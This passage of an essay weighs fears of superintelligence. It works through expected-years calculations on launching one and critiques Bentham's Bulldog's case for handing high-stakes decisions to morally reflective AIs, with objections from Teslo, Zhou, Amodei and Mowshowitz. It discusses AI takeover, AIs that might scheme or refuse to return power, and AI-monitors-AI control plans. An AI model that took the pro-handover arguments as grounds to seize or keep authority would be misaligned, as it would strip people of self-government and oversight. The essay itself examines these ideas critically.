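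Ruth's fear is most reasonable when she can't predict the change and can't undo it. She could have the upgrades one at a time, with a year between them, and give her sister the power to insist on a reversal. The upgraded Ruth might resent that arrangement, perhaps rightly, if she had simply outgrown her sister's idea of her. Still, Ruth is mainly putting herself at risk, which is easier to justify than putting everyone at risk.

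### A gamble with expected years

The same person may fear a superintelligence and hope for one, since it might cure ageing. Suppose Daniel has 40 years left without superintelligence, 1,000 years with a good one and none with a bad one. If p is the chance that it turns out good, launching it gives him 1,000·p expected years. That is better than 40 if

1,000·p > 40, or p > 0.04.

If Daniel counts only his expected years of life, he should favour a launch with a 5 per cent chance of success and a 95 per cent chance of killing him. Most people would refuse, and they have several good reasons.

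Daniel may not think that 1,000 years are worth 25 times as much as 40. The minimum chance of success he needs is the value of his ordinary remaining life divided by the value of the long one. If he thinks the long life would be only twice as good, he needs a 50 per cent chance. For someone who felt, like some people in Minsky's audiences, that human lives were already too long, no chance would be high enough.

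The calculation also assumes that the choice is between launching now and never launching. Suppose that a launch now has a 50 per cent chance of success, but that researchers could raise this to 80 per cent if everyone waited, and Daniel has a 90 per cent chance of living to see the later launch. His chance of getting the long life is then

0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent if he waits, against 50 per cent if he doesn't.

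Waiting gives Daniel 720 expected years instead of 500, not counting the years he lives while waiting. So a completely selfish person who wants to live as long as possible can have a strong reason to delay. With these figures, waiting is better for Daniel as long as it raises the odds from 50 to more than about 56 per cent.

Someone older would reach a different answer. Daniel's mother is 85 and has only a 40 per cent chance of living to see the later launch. Waiting gives her a 32 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.8) of the long life, so if she counts only her own years, she should want to launch now. Now suppose the odds of success are 50 per cent and the delay is a single year. Someone with a 1 per cent annual risk of death gains from waiting if it improves the odds by more than about half a percentage point. Someone with a 10 per cent annual risk, typical of people in their mid-eighties, needs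 an improvement of more than about five and a half points.

But most people also care about what happens to everyone else. Let H be the value Daniel places on humanity's survival, measured in years of his own life, and suppose that humanity will survive if nobody launches a superintelligence. Launching is then worth p·(1,000 + H) to him and not launching is worth 40 + H, so the launch is worthwhile only if

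p > (40 + H) / (1,000 + H).

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of Daniel's life | Chance of success he needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

The threshold falls again if humanity is in danger anyway. With H at 10,000 and a 30 per cent chance that humanity survives without superintelligence, Daniel needs odds of about 28 per cent. Yudkowsky argued for haste in 1999 on similar grounds, because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world if AI didn't arrive first.

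Concern for humanity matters even more when choosing whether to launch now or later, because humanity can wait much longer than an old woman. If Daniel's mother values humanity's survival at more than 600 years of her own life, she should prefer to wait too, although she will probably die before the launch. This assumes that humanity isn't likely to destroy itself in the meantime.

These calculations are about what one person should want, but a launch would affect everyone. A patient can choose a risky operation for himself, but he can't consent to one for everyone else in town. A gamble that is worth taking may also still be terrifying. Someone who has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an operation he badly needs is right to be afraid, even though he should have it.

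### The case for handing over voluntarily

A voluntary handover to AI is the hardest kind of succession to justify fearing, because nobody dies, nobody uses force and, if all goes well, the machines are kind. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, argues for one in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He wants most high-stakes decisions to be made by AIs that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. He is very worried about AIs that would lock in the moral beliefs of present humans.

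He gives three main reasons for handing over to AIs. Evolution built us without caring about morality, while engineers could in principle make AIs as compassionate and honourable as they like. AIs could also become much more intelligent than we are. And they could decide faster, which may be essential if technology starts to change very quickly.

He doesn't want to hand over to AIs yet. First he would want strong evidence that they were not secretly scheming and that they were good at philosophy, perhaps better than the best humans. They should have stable preferences but be willing to revise them for good reasons, and they should already have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. He says current AIs' preferences aren't stable enough.

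Bentham's Bulldog thinks a great deal is at stake. He compares a world that AIs optimise for the correct values, one they optimise for a compromise between reasonable values, and one that nobody optimises for any particular values. He guesses that the second is worth less than a tenth of the first, and the third less than a tenth of the second. If he is right, leaving the world unoptimised would lose more than 99 per cent of the possible value. These guesses depend heavily on his view that value grows with the number of happy minds. Someone who thinks that a few billion people living well is most of what matters would expect a much smaller loss.

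Humans could instead stay in charge and ask wise AIs for advice. He objects that people would ignore it. He expects that if a superintelligence told us that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important, most people wouldn't care much. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

However, the novice and Carlsen both want to win the same game, whereas people in politics disagree about what to aim for as well as how to get it. A better comparison is a patient who refuses an operation. Her surgeon knows far more about medicine, but we still let her refuse, because it is her body and she knows what she is willing to go through.

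His argument also creates a problem about consent. Handing decisions to AIs is better than taking their advice mainly when people would hear the AIs' reasons and still refuse. Bentham's Bulldog expects the AIs' most radical recommendations to be especially unpopular, so people would be agreeing in advance to many decisions that they would reject individually. People can coherently agree to this, as voters do when they accept independent courts knowing that judges will sometimes make rulings they dislike. But voters can amend a constitution, and they usually have some idea of what the judges will do.

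### Whether a handover would disenfranchise people

One of Bentham's Bulldog's replies to the worry that a handover would take away people's say is that we already let representatives decide for us, and nobody thinks it outrageous that children can't vote. But we can dismiss representatives, and children grow up. If we handed over to minds permanently ahead of us, we could neither dismiss them nor catch up with them.

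Another reply is that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise more beings than handing over power would. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital, and suggests handing over power by giving them political rights, after which they would outvote us. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and argues that at least billions of them would benefit for each person who lost influence.

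If such minds exist and can suffer, it would be very wrong to ignore their interests. But we don't have to create a quadrillion of them, and minds that never exist don't need votes. Also, if voters could copy themselves, one voter could outvote everyone else. If 8 billion people had one vote each and one digital mind made 80 billion copies of itself, each with a vote, it and its copies would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Whoever decided how many copies to allow would in effect decide the election.

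He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would meet many people's objections, but humans would still govern the place where they live, so it is much less of a handover than the one in his title. It also relies on the AIs to keep the agreement once they control nearly everything else.

His most interesting argument is a dilemma about changing values. Our values will either stay the same for millions of years or change. Keeping them the same would require something as frightening as the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. If they change, he says, we can't object to reflective AIs on the grounds that they would end up with values alien to ours. Without those AIs, the values that spread best would dominate, and those might be neither ours nor good.

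This is a good reply to someone who wants values to stay as they are, but a weaker one to someone who wants people to help decide how they change. Everyone's tastes change with age, but that is no reason to let a stranger choose the new ones.

Bentham's Bulldog adds that you already have a reason to do what you would want to do if you knew more. If your drink is poisoned and you don't know it, you have a reason to put it down, even though you want it. The example works because you already want to stay alive. It's less clear that you have a reason to act on what a much wiser version of you would want, if that version had stopped caring about the people you love. He would reply that moral facts, if there are any, are by definition what you ought to care about. That returns to the argument between Williams and Singer about which side to be on.

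### The objection from self-determination

In November 2026 the idea became controversial in Silicon Valley under the name "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) wrote that, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she had found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A man building AI at a big company told her that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was still much better than everyone dying.

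Teslo was responding partly to Scott Alexander, who had described several versions of handover. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Teslo thinks Alexander favours "God", in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

She doubts anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent. Her main objection is that even if it were, we would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction we no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, how people would remain useful to each other, or when most of humanity would have agreed to any of it.

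A defender of handover could answer that a kind machine would know how much people value governing themselves and would let them do it. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if the best arrangement leaves people to run their own affairs, wise AIs would realise this and allow it. But people would then govern themselves only for as long as the AIs thought it best. In the same way, a king who always follows the result of a referendum is much better than one who doesn't, but his subjects still depend on his good nature.

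How much the loss of self-government matters depends on the alternative. If the choice really were between a benevolent machine and extinction, most people would rightly choose the machine. They could still regard the loss as real, and fear it.

Zhou (2026) goes further in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, which he wrote shortly before his daughter's birth, wanting it on record that he does not consent. He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself. In his view, every person and society is a coalition of wills struggling for control, so a permanent peace would mean permanent losers, who would be right to reject their disempowerment. He therefore thinks no single power could be trustworthy enough to have authority over everyone.

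The first part of this isn't decisive, because an AI could be imperfect and still rule better than humans. His point about permanent losers is stronger. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because there will be another one. If a handover were final, its opponents would lack that reason to accept it.

### What the AI companies say

That same month, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees close to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. The article also says that rivals had privately worried that talk of ceding control increased political opposition to the industry.

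Amodei called the suggestion absurd. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he pointed out that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, we should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. This directly answers two of Bentham's Bulldog's three reasons, intelligence and speed, and presumably covers the third, virtue, too.

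Amodei also distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction seems right, but many small delegations could add up to a large one. According to the Straits Times, he told the New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in safety-critical cases, and he predicted in late 2024 that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around. Neither remark shows that he wants AIs to govern, since the first could refer to particular tasks and the second is a forecast. The newspaper also reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang have also spoken against giving up control, while their companies continue to build more capable AIs.

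In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover to AI but have nothing better to offer. He argues that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AIs, either involves something worse or would soon fail.

Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from Boaz Barak, who wants humans to use AIs to monitor and control other AIs, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that we would quickly lose control on our current path, and that his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. If Mowshowitz is right, a company can't sincerely oppose handover and also race to build a superintelligence. But his conclusion depends on how well he has surveyed the alternatives, and someone may think of a better alternative.

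It matters whether people would have a chance to refuse. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even a gradual handover would involve specific decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. That is true of formal power, but people can lose practical power without deciding to. For example, a city might let an AI run its water supply and, because the AI does it so well, stop training engineers. Twenty years later the council would still have the legal right to take over, but none of its staff would know how.

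Bentham's Bulldog would like any early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for humans to take back power. He also argues that keeping humans in charge isn't obviously the safer starting point, because humans have locked in harmful institutions too. But keeping humans in charge is easier to reverse, since they could still hand power to AIs next year, when they know more about them. After a handover, humans could regain power only if the AIs were willing to return it, or if enough people had kept the skills and the means to take it.
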